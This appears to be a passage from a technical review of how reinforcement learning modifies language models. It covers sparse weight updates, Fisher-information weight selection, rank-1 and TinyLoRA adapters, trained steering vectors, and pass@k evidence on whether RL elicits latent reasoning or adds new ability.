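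**Model geometry.** Pretraining leaves a model much more sensitive to some changes than to others. Each weight matrix amplifies its input strongly along a few directions and weakly along many others. Zhu and colleagues argue that the limit on each step steers RL away from the strong directions, because small movements along them would change the model's behaviour too much.

**Precision.** Rounding then hides the movements that are too small to store.

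The first gate limits single steps, so a model can still drift far over thousands of them. In one of Zhu and colleagues' runs, the KL divergence from the starting model rose throughout. The limit on weight changes also depends on the least sensitive direction in which the model moves, so it allows large changes along a direction that barely affects the outputs.

For the second gate, Zhu and colleagues compared the strong directions of each matrix before and after training. SFT rotated them considerably, while RL barely rotated them. They found the same in models trained by RL to use tools and search the web, and in models trained on human preferences. However, RL updates are much smaller than SFT updates overall, and a smaller update rotates a matrix less, whatever the update's direction. So this result can't show that RL avoids the strong directions.

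Zhu and colleagues ran a more specific test on individual weights. They rebuilt each matrix from its strong directions alone and called the largest entries of the result its principal weights. RL changed these less often than expected by chance, and it changed weights close to zero more often. But rounding would produce the same pattern even if training did not steer updates away from principal weights, because a small weight needs only a small movement to change its stored value, and principal weights tend to be large. When they left out principal weights that were themselves small, the overlap between principal and changed weights fell further, which is also expected from rounding. Measuring how far each weight moved in float32 would distinguish the two explanations.

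### Rotating a layer without changing what it does

Zhu and colleagues' most inventive experiment changed the geometry of a model while keeping its behaviour the same. In an attention layer, one matrix (V) produces a vector v that another matrix (O) then reads. Let R be a rotation. If both matrices are multiplied by R, every number in them changes, but the layer's output doesn't:

(vR)(OR)ᵀ = v R Rᵀ Oᵀ = v Oᵀ

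The superscript ᵀ means rows and columns are swapped. R Rᵀ cancels because rotating a vector and then rotating it back leaves it unchanged. The researchers did this to layers 20 and 25 of Qwen3-4B-Base, and in layer 20 they also shuffled the order of the attention heads. They then ran RL and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run.

In the layers Zhu and colleagues had left alone, the overlap with the ordinary run stayed high, but in the two layers they had altered, it fell to the level expected by chance. They conclude that the pretrained model's geometry determines where RL's changes occur.

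The result fits their theory, but rounding explains it equally well. For example, a single step of 0.000003 changes the stored value of a weight of 0.0001 but not that of a weight of 0.03. Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives about 0.0211 and 0.0213, and the same step then changes neither. Rotation mixes large and small values across a layer, so the weights that are easy to change end up in different positions. Shuffling the heads alone also moves the positions of the changes, because each head's changes move with it.

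The rotated model computes the same function as the original, yet RL visibly changes a different set of its weights. So which weights visibly change must depend at least partly on how the weights represent that function, not only on the function itself.

### The Fisher account

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, try to predict which weights matter from the model alone, before any RL. (Yufan Zhang, the first author, did not write the studies of probes and circuits by other researchers named Zhang.) For each weight i, they compute the diagonal Fisher information:

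F_i = average of h_i², where h_i = ∂ log π(y) / ∂θ_i

Here y is an answer the model itself wrote, π(y) is the probability it gave that answer, and θ_i is the weight. h_i measures how much a small increase in the weight would raise the answer's log-probability. A small change to a weight with low Fisher information has little effect on how likely the model is to write its usual answers. The calculation uses neither the reward nor a teacher.

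They prove that a weight with low Fisher information must also have a small RL gradient. The proof takes three steps:

1. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. If changing a weight makes some answers more likely, it must make others less likely, and the average of h_i over the model's own answers is exactly zero.
2. The RL gradient is g_i = average of r × h_i, where r is the reward. Since h_i averages to zero, subtracting the prompt's mean reward r̄ changes nothing, so g_i = average of (r − r̄) × h_i.
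3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never larger than the product of the two root mean squares. This gives |g_i| ≤ √(average of (r − r̄)²) × √F_i.

Suppose the model gives a correct answer 25% of the time and a wrong one 75% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. For a small increase in one weight, h is 0.3 for the correct answer and −0.1 for the wrong one, which average to zero. F is then 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.03, and the gradient is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. The bound is √0.1875 × √0.03, which is also 0.075. The gradient always equals the bound when there are only two possible answers, and is usually smaller when there are more.

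For a pass-or-fail reward, the first factor cannot exceed 0.5. In SFT, it depends on how much more often the teacher writes an answer than the model does. If the teacher writes an answer 100 times as often as the model, the factor can become very large, and even a weight with low Fisher information may get a large gradient. The formula thus gives a reason why training on the teacher's text would change the weights more than training on the model's own text.

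Zhang and colleagues also suggest why Fisher information is low for most weights. After "She drank a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are likely. A weight that makes the model favour drinks would raise both scores and barely change the choice between them, so its Fisher information would be low. In their measurements, average Fisher information was 16% of what it would have been if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely, and it fell to 4% during RL. Part of this gap must come from the model's confidence, since a model that is certain of its next token has no Fisher information there.

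The bound applies to the expected gradient at one step, not the total change after many steps. Because Adam rescales gradients, a weight with a small gradient can still take steps of normal size if the gradient is consistent. The Fisher account therefore better explains which changes are useful than which weights end up with a new stored value. With SGD, the useful changes and the changes in stored values probably match more closely, since its steps are proportional to the gradient.

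### Weights chosen before training

If Fisher information identifies the useful weights, training only those should work nearly as well as training all of them. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights before RL, using 800 answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues needed a full RL run to choose their mask. Zhang and colleagues then froze all the other weights and ran 1,000 steps of RL on mathematics problems. For comparison, they also trained random sets of weights of the same size.

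The untrained model solved 22.7% of the MATH500 problems and the fully trained one 56.4%. The table gives the scores when RL could change only part of the model, averaged over four training runs for each set of weights.

| Share of weights trained | Highest Fisher information | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.7% | 23.2% |
| 0.1% | 51.4% | 23.9% |
| 0.5% | 54.0% | 26.4% |
| 1% | 55.0% | 31.1% |
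| 5% | 56.0% | 47.6% |

Training only the Fisher set, at 0.1% of the weights (about 1.7 million), recovered 85% of the gain from full training, while training a random set of the same size recovered almost none. The same approach worked in distillation on text written by the model being trained, where 0.5% of the weights recovered 89% of the gain on the 2024 AIME. That exact figure is unreliable because the test has only 30 problems and the model trained for only 20 steps.

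The ranking was also fairly stable, with 71% to 78% of the weights that began with the highest Fisher information still in the top group at later points in training. A set of weights chosen at the start therefore stays useful, at least over 1,000 steps on one kind of problem.

### Why random weights sometimes do as well

Adewuyi and colleagues got a very different result for random sets when they ran RL on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights and let it change only a random 1%. Nearly all of the 20 sets they tried did as well as full training or better on mathematics problems and a name-sorting task. In the 1.5B model, each set contained about 15 million weights, and any two sets would share only about 150,000. Performance held up when RL could change as few as about 0.05% of the weights, but fell sharply at 0.01% and below.

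The two studies probably disagree because of the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues used 0.0000005 for every run. Adewuyi and colleagues tuned it for each set size, raising it from 0.000001 for full training to 0.0001 for 1% of the weights and 0.001 for 0.1%. For random sets of 0.1%, their learning rate was 2,000 times that of Zhang and colleagues.

When fewer weights can change, each has to move further, so training needs a higher learning rate. Suppose a model's output is the sum of 100 weights and has to rise by 0.1. Full training can add 0.001 to every weight. If only one weight can change, it must move by 0.1, which would take 100 times as many steps at the original learning rate. Adewuyi and colleagues' best learning rates follow almost exactly this rule, at 100 times the usual value for 1% of the weights and 1,000 times for 0.1%. A random set trained at the usual rate may only be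 learning slowly, and a run of 1,000 steps would end long before it caught up.

The weights with the highest Fisher information don't need such a boost, because small changes to them already have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues' table is therefore good evidence that these weights learn fastest at a given learning rate, but not that the others couldn't learn the same thing. Zhang and colleagues note that the useful subset "need not be unique". Tuning the learning rate separately for the Fisher sets and the random sets would give a fairer comparison.

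Adewuyi and colleagues explain their result with a more general form of the same idea. For one model and task, they found that only about 44 directions in weight space, out of 490 million, had much effect on the outputs. If each direction is spread over many weights, then changing almost any large enough set of weights can move the model along it. Their argument assumes that no single weight dominates a direction, which fits poorly with the finding that some weights have much higher Fisher information than others. Their runs also lasted only 100 to 150 steps, and the models collapsed more often during training than with full fine-tuning.

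Zhu and colleagues tested their theory against a random set, starting RL from a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights that RL could change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal weights only | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| All except principal weights | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
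| Small weights only | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Small or non-principal weights | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random weights | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst results, as the theory predicts. But training the small or non-principal weights, which should work best under the theory, beat training a random set of the same size by only 0.9 points after 320 steps and 1.5 points after 500. Nearly all of the 1.5-point difference came from the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. On the other three benchmarks, the two sets were within 0.4 points of each other.

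### What the location of the changes can't reveal

These experiments suggest that some weights are easier or quicker to train than others, but that many different sets of weights can support the same learning. If so, the location of the weights that RL changes is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

Which weights change depends heavily on factors unrelated to the task. A weight is more likely to change if it is close to zero, the learning rate is high, or the optimizer uses adaptive steps. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, RL runs on mathematics, code and a mixture of subjects changed many of the same weights. If learning mathematics and learning code change largely the same weights, we can't tell from the location of the changes which one a model has learned.

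Even if the locations of the changes matched perfectly, we still wouldn't know the direction or size of each change, and the separate RL updates that Wu and colleagues compared pointed in unrelated directions. Each weight also helps process every token, whatever the subject, so it doesn't belong to a single skill.

The number of changed weights isn't a good guide to the effects of training either. Shenfeld and colleagues found that neither the size nor the sparsity of the weight changes consistently predicted how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting much better, explaining about 71% of the variation between their language models. When they trained a model by SFT on text written by an RL-trained model, the new model kept as much of its earlier ability as the RL-trained model had. This suggests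 that forgetting depends more on the outputs a model learns to produce than on the method that teaches it.

A more direct test of what the changed weights do would be to restore groups of them to their base values and see which reasoning steps disappear. Restoring random groups that had moved equally far would show whether any of the original groups had a distinct role.

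## How small a change is enough to make a base model reason?

A very small change is enough, at least in school and competition mathematics. Training one vector per layer with RL recovered at least 80% of the gain from full training in several Qwen and Llama models, and training 13 numbers recovered about two thirds of the gain in an instruction-tuned Qwen model. Changes this small can't contain the mathematics, so the network must already have most of the mechanisms it needs. The base model may still have been unable to reason that way, because a small change can also make existing parts work together for the first time.

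Training only the weights with the highest Fisher information is one way to restrict in advance what RL can change. The experiments below instead freeze the whole model and train a few added parameters.

### How a rank-1 adapter works

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, scaled by a constant γ:

W′ = W + γBA

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. For an input x, the layer then computes

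W′x = Wx + γ(a·x)b

Suppose γ = 1, a = (1, 0, 2), b = (0.1, 0) and x = (3, 1, 1). Then a·x = 5, and the adapter adds (0.5, 0) to the output. The direction a determines when the adapter acts and how strongly, while b determines what it adds. A steering vector is simpler because it adds the same b for every input.

A rank-1 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 parameters, or one for every 2,048 of the matrix's weights, which number about 16.8 million. Training the adapter still changes nearly all of those weights, because the weight in row i and column j changes by γ b_i a_j, where b and a are the adapter's two vectors and γ is a scaling factor. A "small" change here means one with few independent parameters, whereas update sparsity depends on how many weights change.

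### A rank-1 adapter trained on a teacher's reasoning

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put a rank-1 adapter on all seven weight matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained the adapters by distillation, using 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Together the adapters have under 10 million weights, less than 0.03% as many as the model.

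| Test | Starting model | Rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The starting model was already good at MATH500, and even the fully fine-tuned version was trained on only 1,000 examples. Ward and colleagues think models trained on more data probably learn circuits that theirs did not.

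Each adapter produces one number per token, a·x, so its role can be studied by finding the text that makes this number large. One adapter responds to the word "Wait" and the punctuation around it, another to single-letter variables and exponents, and another to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. Compared with ordinary MLP neurons, the adapters respond more often to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the connecting phrases of reasoning. A language model judged that only 22% of the adapters had a single clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder trained on all 448 numbers together found about 2,000 features, and 62% of these were judged to have a single clear meaning.

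Removing the attention adapters lowered scores but left the model better than it started. Removing the MLP adapters lowered them much more, and on one of the three tests the model fell below its starting score. This agrees with the poor results of the swapped-MLP baseline.

The causal effect of the directions is less clear. Ward and colleagues saw no effect from steering with them until the strength was more than 50 times normal. The model then tended to write "Wait", much as the distilled Llama did under random noise.

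### Rank-1 adapters under RL

*LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that rank-1 adapters match training all the weights in RL. The main test used the Llama-3.1-8B base model, with a reward for correct answers to GSM8K or MATH problems. The researchers avoided Qwen for this test because its pretraining data included material that improves its mathematics. Rank-1 adapters for the Llama model have about 3 million weights. With the best learning rate for each method, they reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise of RL. A larger experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base also gave almost identical learning curves, and both versions learned to backtrack and check their work.

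Thinking Machines had expected this after estimating how much information the training provides. If each attempt gives one bit, pass or fail, then 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each give at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of weights in the adapters. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's training, because by the same count it provided few enough bits. Large supervised datasets, by contrast, can contain more information than a small adapter can hold.

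The count limits how much information the model can get from the reward, but 320,000 bits is 40 kilobytes, enough for a substantial computer program. This rules out RL teaching the model a large body of facts through the reward, but not a new procedure.

Matching full training also requires careful tuning. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that high-rank adapters could collapse under GRPO, and attributed its disagreement with Thinking Machines to batch size, learning-rate schedule and other settings. Because the failures came at high rank, they seem to reflect unstable training more than a lack of capacity.

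### One trained vector per layer

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, removed the conditional part of the adapter. They added one vector to each layer's output, the same for every token, and trained only those vectors, using RL with a reward for a correct boxed answer. The table shows their results from training and testing on MATH.

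| Starting model | Trained numbers | Before | Vectors only | Full RL | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43,008 | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43,008 | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 131,072 | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% | 92% |

Rank-4 adapters, which can vary with the input, closed part or all of the remaining gap in most cases.

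The models in the first and third rows, which start at about 1% on MATH, are probably failing to box their answers, or to stop, more than they are failing at mathematics. Some of their gain must then come from learning the format, which a fixed vector can plausibly teach. The two models with higher starting scores are better evidence, and the vectors recovered 88% and 92% of their gains.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that RL amplifies reasoning skills already latent in the model, but their conclusion depends on a "working assumption" that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. The assumption is reasonable for single features because the vector does no computation. It is weaker for the whole model, because every later layer processes the shifted activations nonlinearly and could respond in ways that no ordinary input produces.

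### What the trained vectors do

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, studied the models' internals. It used RL to train vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and averaged accuracy over six mathematics tests. Full RL raised Qwen's accuracy from 14.3% to 43.8%. A vector in every layer raised it to 42.9%, or 97% of that gain, and a single vector of 3,584 numbers at layer 14 raised it to 40.0%, or 87%.

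These scores come from sampling each token in proportion to its probability. If the base Qwen model always picks its most probable token instead, it scores 24.8%, so more than a third of the gain from full RL is available without RL. The base Llama model scores 11.7% with sampling and 21.5% when it always picks the most probable token, compared with 26.4% after full RL, so changing how tokens are picked gives two thirds of the gain. Much of what RL did in these runs was to make the model pick its most probable tokens more often.

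The vector in the last layer is the easiest to understand, because no later layer processes it. In Qwen it mainly raises the probability that the answer begins with "To", and it closes about half the gap to full RL by itself. Appending "To" to each prompt of the base model raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. These are the clearest cases of elicitation in this literature, because adding one word to the prompt produces most of the trained vector's gain.

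A vector added one layer earlier improves performance more. It works mostly through the final layer's MLP, which training did not change, and in Qwen it leaves the attention pattern almost unchanged. Besides "To", it favours words that continue a solution, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", and symbols that start a new line or a comment in Python code.

The middle-layer vectors, which nobody has yet explained, produce the largest gains. The shift from an early vector spreads out as it passes through the network and becomes nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers, so early vectors don't simply produce the same shift as later ones.

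Vectors also transfer between related models, though unevenly. Sinii and colleagues moved the vectors trained on the Llama-3.1-8B base into its instruction-tuned version and got 74% of the gain that the instruct model's own vectors give. Moving the instruct model's vectors into the base gave 28% of the gain from the base's own vectors. Among the 7B Qwen models, the shares ranged from −34% to 74%, with one transfer making the model worse. Where transfer works, the vectors' effect must depend on something the models have in common, most likely from their shared pretraining.

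### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the adapter further with a method called TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the strongest directions of the original matrix, usually the top two. The P_i are small random matrices that stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v_1 to v_u, which many of the model's weight matrices can share. When they do, changing one number shifts weights throughout the model in a random pattern chosen in advance.

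They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on the hardest MATH problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before | Trained numbers | After | Full RL | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 16 | 37.1% | 48.0% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 252 | 45.0% | 48.0% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 13 | 50.1% | 55.2% | 66% |
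| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 196 | 53.2% | 55.2% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | 196 | 43.7% | 59.5% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | 100,352 | 55.0% | 59.5% | 80% |

The last model is the only one without instruction training, and it needed about 500 times as many trained parameters to recover a similar share. The headline 13-parameter result therefore comes from a model that already followed instructions and solved many of the problems. The "before" and "full RL" scores also come from another group's paper, so small differences in testing could change the shares.

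The baseline for the best-known figure, 91% on GSM8K after training 13 numbers, is also inconsistent. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in their text but 88.2% in their results on the six tests. Measured from 88.2%, the gain is about 3 points rather than 15.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is more robust. On GSM8K, RL reached 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120, while SFT reached 83% and 84%. SFT needed at least a million parameters to do as well. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on example solutions has to store every detail of the text, useful or not, whereas the reward depends only on what matters for the answer.

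Morris and colleagues propose that 13 numbers could be enough because the knowledge was already in the model and only its "style" had to change, for instance towards longer answers. Llama needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen for the same accuracy, and fewer than five barely helped it. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have been trained on similar problems in pretraining. If so, part of its improvement could come from memory of those problems.

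### Where small adapters fall short

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a lower limit on how small the change can be. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, they ran RL on distilled models that could already reason. The average score rose from 40.5% to 44.9% with full training and to 42.5% with rank-32 LoRA. VeRA, which trains only scaling vectors between frozen random matrices, reached 40.7%, about 5% of the gain from full training. They conclude that extreme compression of the trainable parameters prevents models from learning complex reasoning.

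Their main comparison used the same learning rate, 0.00001, for every method. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate that suits full training, and Morris and colleagues chose the best of several rates for each adapter size. As with the random sets of weights, the smallest adapters may only have been learning slowly. The total gain here is also only 4.4 points, so noise matters more.

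The type of teacher makes a bigger difference. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained one fixed vector per layer to imitate an RL-trained model. The starting models, from the R1-Distill and Qwen3 families, could already reason. On most tasks the vectors recovered over 85% of the RL gain. Vectors trained to imitate teachers without RL training did much worse and sometimes collapsed. The weak results of category vectors on distilled models fit this pattern. Fixed vectors also failed near the output, but varying their strength from token to token solved much of that problem.

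Adapters can also fail at tasks that require something the model lacks. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), a model fine-tuned to follow multi-step procedures in conversation scored about half as well with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. Raising the rank from 16 to 128, which increased the number of trained weights from 13 million to 104 million, didn't help. The larger adapter has thousands of times more trained weights than the vectors needed in mathematics, which suggests that mathematics is an unusually favourable case for small changes.

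### From a small change to latent ability

The core of the argument for latent ability is sound. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, the size of 26 characters of plain text. That is too little to encode algebra, or even the multiplication table, so whatever computes the answers after training must already have been in the frozen weights or the fixed patterns built from them.

This establishes that the base model already had the parts of reasoning. Suppose a software library can sort lists and search them, but no program in it does both. A two-line script can add that ability by calling one function and then the other. RL could likewise make a small change that gets the model to combine checking, case-splitting and calculation in a way the base model never does by itself. The size of the change is the same whether the base model used that combination rarely or never.

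The final change can be tiny even when it is easier to find by training a larger adapter first. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B by RL with a rank-64 adapter, then distilled the result into a TinyLoRA adapter that was on average about 14,800 times more compressible. (Yuxuan Zhu is not the Zhu of *The Path Not Taken*.) The small adapter kept 84% to 97% of the large one's accuracy, though that accuracy includes what the untrained model could already do. Running RL directly on the small adapter earned about 10% less reward in the same number of steps.

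Their mathematics also shows what smallness does prove. If an adapter compresses to C bits and was trained on m problems, its accuracy on new problems of the same kind is, with high probability, lower than on the training problems by at most roughly

√(C × ln 2 / 2m)

For C = 1,000 and m = 456,285, the size of their mathematics set, this comes to about 3 points. An adapter that small can't memorise the training answers, so it must have learned something general. Zhu and colleagues call what it learned "new capabilities", while Sinii and colleagues treat similarly small changes as proof that the skills were latent. The formula can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't include any measure of what the base model could do before training.

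## Does reinforcement learning draw out existing ability or add new ability?

Reinforcement learning does both, depending on the task. On standard mathematics benchmarks, it mostly makes a model more reliable on problems that the base model already solves occasionally. On artificial tasks that require combining skills, it has taught models to solve problems that the starting model almost never solved in 1,000 attempts. Comparing the internals of the base and trained models can show that the base model had the component skills, but not whether it could combine them.

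### What the base model might lack

A reasoning model can usually solve a problem that its base model usually gets wrong for several reasons, each of which leads to different predictions. The base model might find a correct solution only occasionally, say in five attempts out of 256. It might be able to carry out every step but never put the steps together. Or it might lack a skill, such as applying a theorem that never appeared in its training data.

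| What the base model lacks | When sampled many times | In internal comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | It solves the problem occasionally | Both models share nearly all features, and a small push makes the base model reason well |
| The combination | It fails, but passes a separate test of each step | Both models share the features for each step, but differ in which step triggers which |
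| A skill | It fails, and also fails a test of at least one step | The reasoning model has new features for the missing step, and steering the base model doesn't help |

Elicitation means training raises the success rate on problems the base model already solves within a stated number of attempts. A new capability means the trained model solves problems the base model does not solve in that many attempts. The limit on attempts matters because a language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof.

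Most of the disagreement is about whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new skill. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, say it does. (This is a different paper from the study of hidden error signals by Yuan, Su and colleagues.) Someone who looks only at the individual skills would say the base model already had everything it needed.

### How pass@k works

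Researchers usually measure what a base model can reach with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a base model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds (pass@256) is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. If RL raises the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) to 60%, pass@1 rises by 58 percentage points but pass@256 by only 0.6. A large gain at pass@1 with no gain at pass@256 therefore suggests that RL made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

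Benchmark scores average over many problems, so a base model can score below its RL-trained version with one attempt per problem but above it with many. Suppose the base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and RL raises A to 90% but lowers B to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while average pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, falls from 99.7% to 61%.

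Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

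If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its success rate on that problem could still be as high as about 1%, so failing every attempt doesn't show that the model can't solve it.

### Base models catch up at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pass@k before and after RL. The mathematics experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all of which went straight from pretraining to RL. For programming and for mathematics problems with images, the starting models had already had instruction training or distillation.

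The RL-trained models were ahead when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models generally caught up and passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark of quantitative problems, a 32B base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, two models known for strong scores on that test began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but fell behind as k grew.

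To see how this develops during training, Yue and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions. They tested the model on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
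| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Given many attempts, the base model could solve 69.1% of the Omni-MATH problems. After 450 steps of RL, the trained model solved only 28.3% in a single attempt, so RL had made only part of the base model's ability reliable. Even with many attempts, the trained model could solve about 43 fewer problems than the base model. Results from early in training are less negative. After comparable training, the models produced by all six RL algorithms tested scored slightly higher than the base model at pass@256 on MATH500, though by at most about six problems out of 500. The evidence that RL narrows what a model can solve comes mainly from later in training.

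In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which Qwen2.5-7B had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model would plausibly write the RL-trained model's answers. They measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model, and found that the RL-trained model's answers were among the most predictable to the base model. This is weak evidence that the base model could have produced them, because the test covered only two problems and perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer. In a 1,000-token answer where the base model gives each token a probability of 0.9, lowering one token's probability to 0.0001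 raises the perplexity only from 1.11 to 1.12, but makes the whole answer 9,000 times less likely. This matters because earlier experiments found that base models go wrong at a few decisive tokens.

The distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed clearly ahead of its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k, while an RL-trained version of the same base did not. Imitating a stronger model therefore seems to extend the range of problems a model can solve, at least on this test.

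### RL-level accuracy from better sampling

If RL mainly makes good answers more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same without RL. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested this by sampling whole answers in proportion to p^4, where p is the base model's probability of giving that answer. This favours answers that were already likely.

Lowering the sampling temperature does something similar, but one token at a time. Suppose the base model can write one answer starting with A, with probability 0.4, or three answers starting with B, each with probability 0.2. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives the first token A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so it picks B more often. Sampling whole answers in proportion to p² gives the A answer a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the three B answers a total weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12,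 so it more often picks A, the start of the most probable answer.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate this by repeated rewriting, a method they call power sampling. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It replaces the old text x with the new text x′ with probability

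min(1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)])

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. A rewrite that the base model finds more probable tends to survive. After ten rounds, the model writes the next block. The algorithm never checks whether an answer is correct.

The table shows accuracy on MATH500 with one final answer per problem.

| Starting model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
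|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

Power sampling recovered about 86% of the RL gain in both Qwen models, and low temperature alone recovered more than half. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling beat the GRPO models, which had been trained only on mathematics. It also had a higher pass@k than GRPO on MATH500 for every k above 1. It uses about nine times as many tokens per answer. *Sample Where You Struggle*, one of the 2026 papers that build on the method, uses the model's uncertainty to guide the resampling.

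These results are good evidence that the two Qwen models lacked reliability more than skill on MATH500. They don't show that sampling can replace RL in general. The GRPO runs were modest, and the one on Phi barely improved the model. Power sampling also depends on correct answers being among the more probable ones, which is less likely on hard problems.

### Lucky answers and lost formatting

A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely. Answers to the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. If base models got their large-k scores this way, pass@k would overstate their ability.

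Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 hard problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of its 25. For the 2024 AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could guess without reasoning. Among hard problems with a clear verdict, the base model had a sound solution for five of its six, and the RL-trained model for four of its six. The pattern was the same on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck. Lucky answers therefore don't seem to explain the main result, though the hand-checked AIME sample is tiny.

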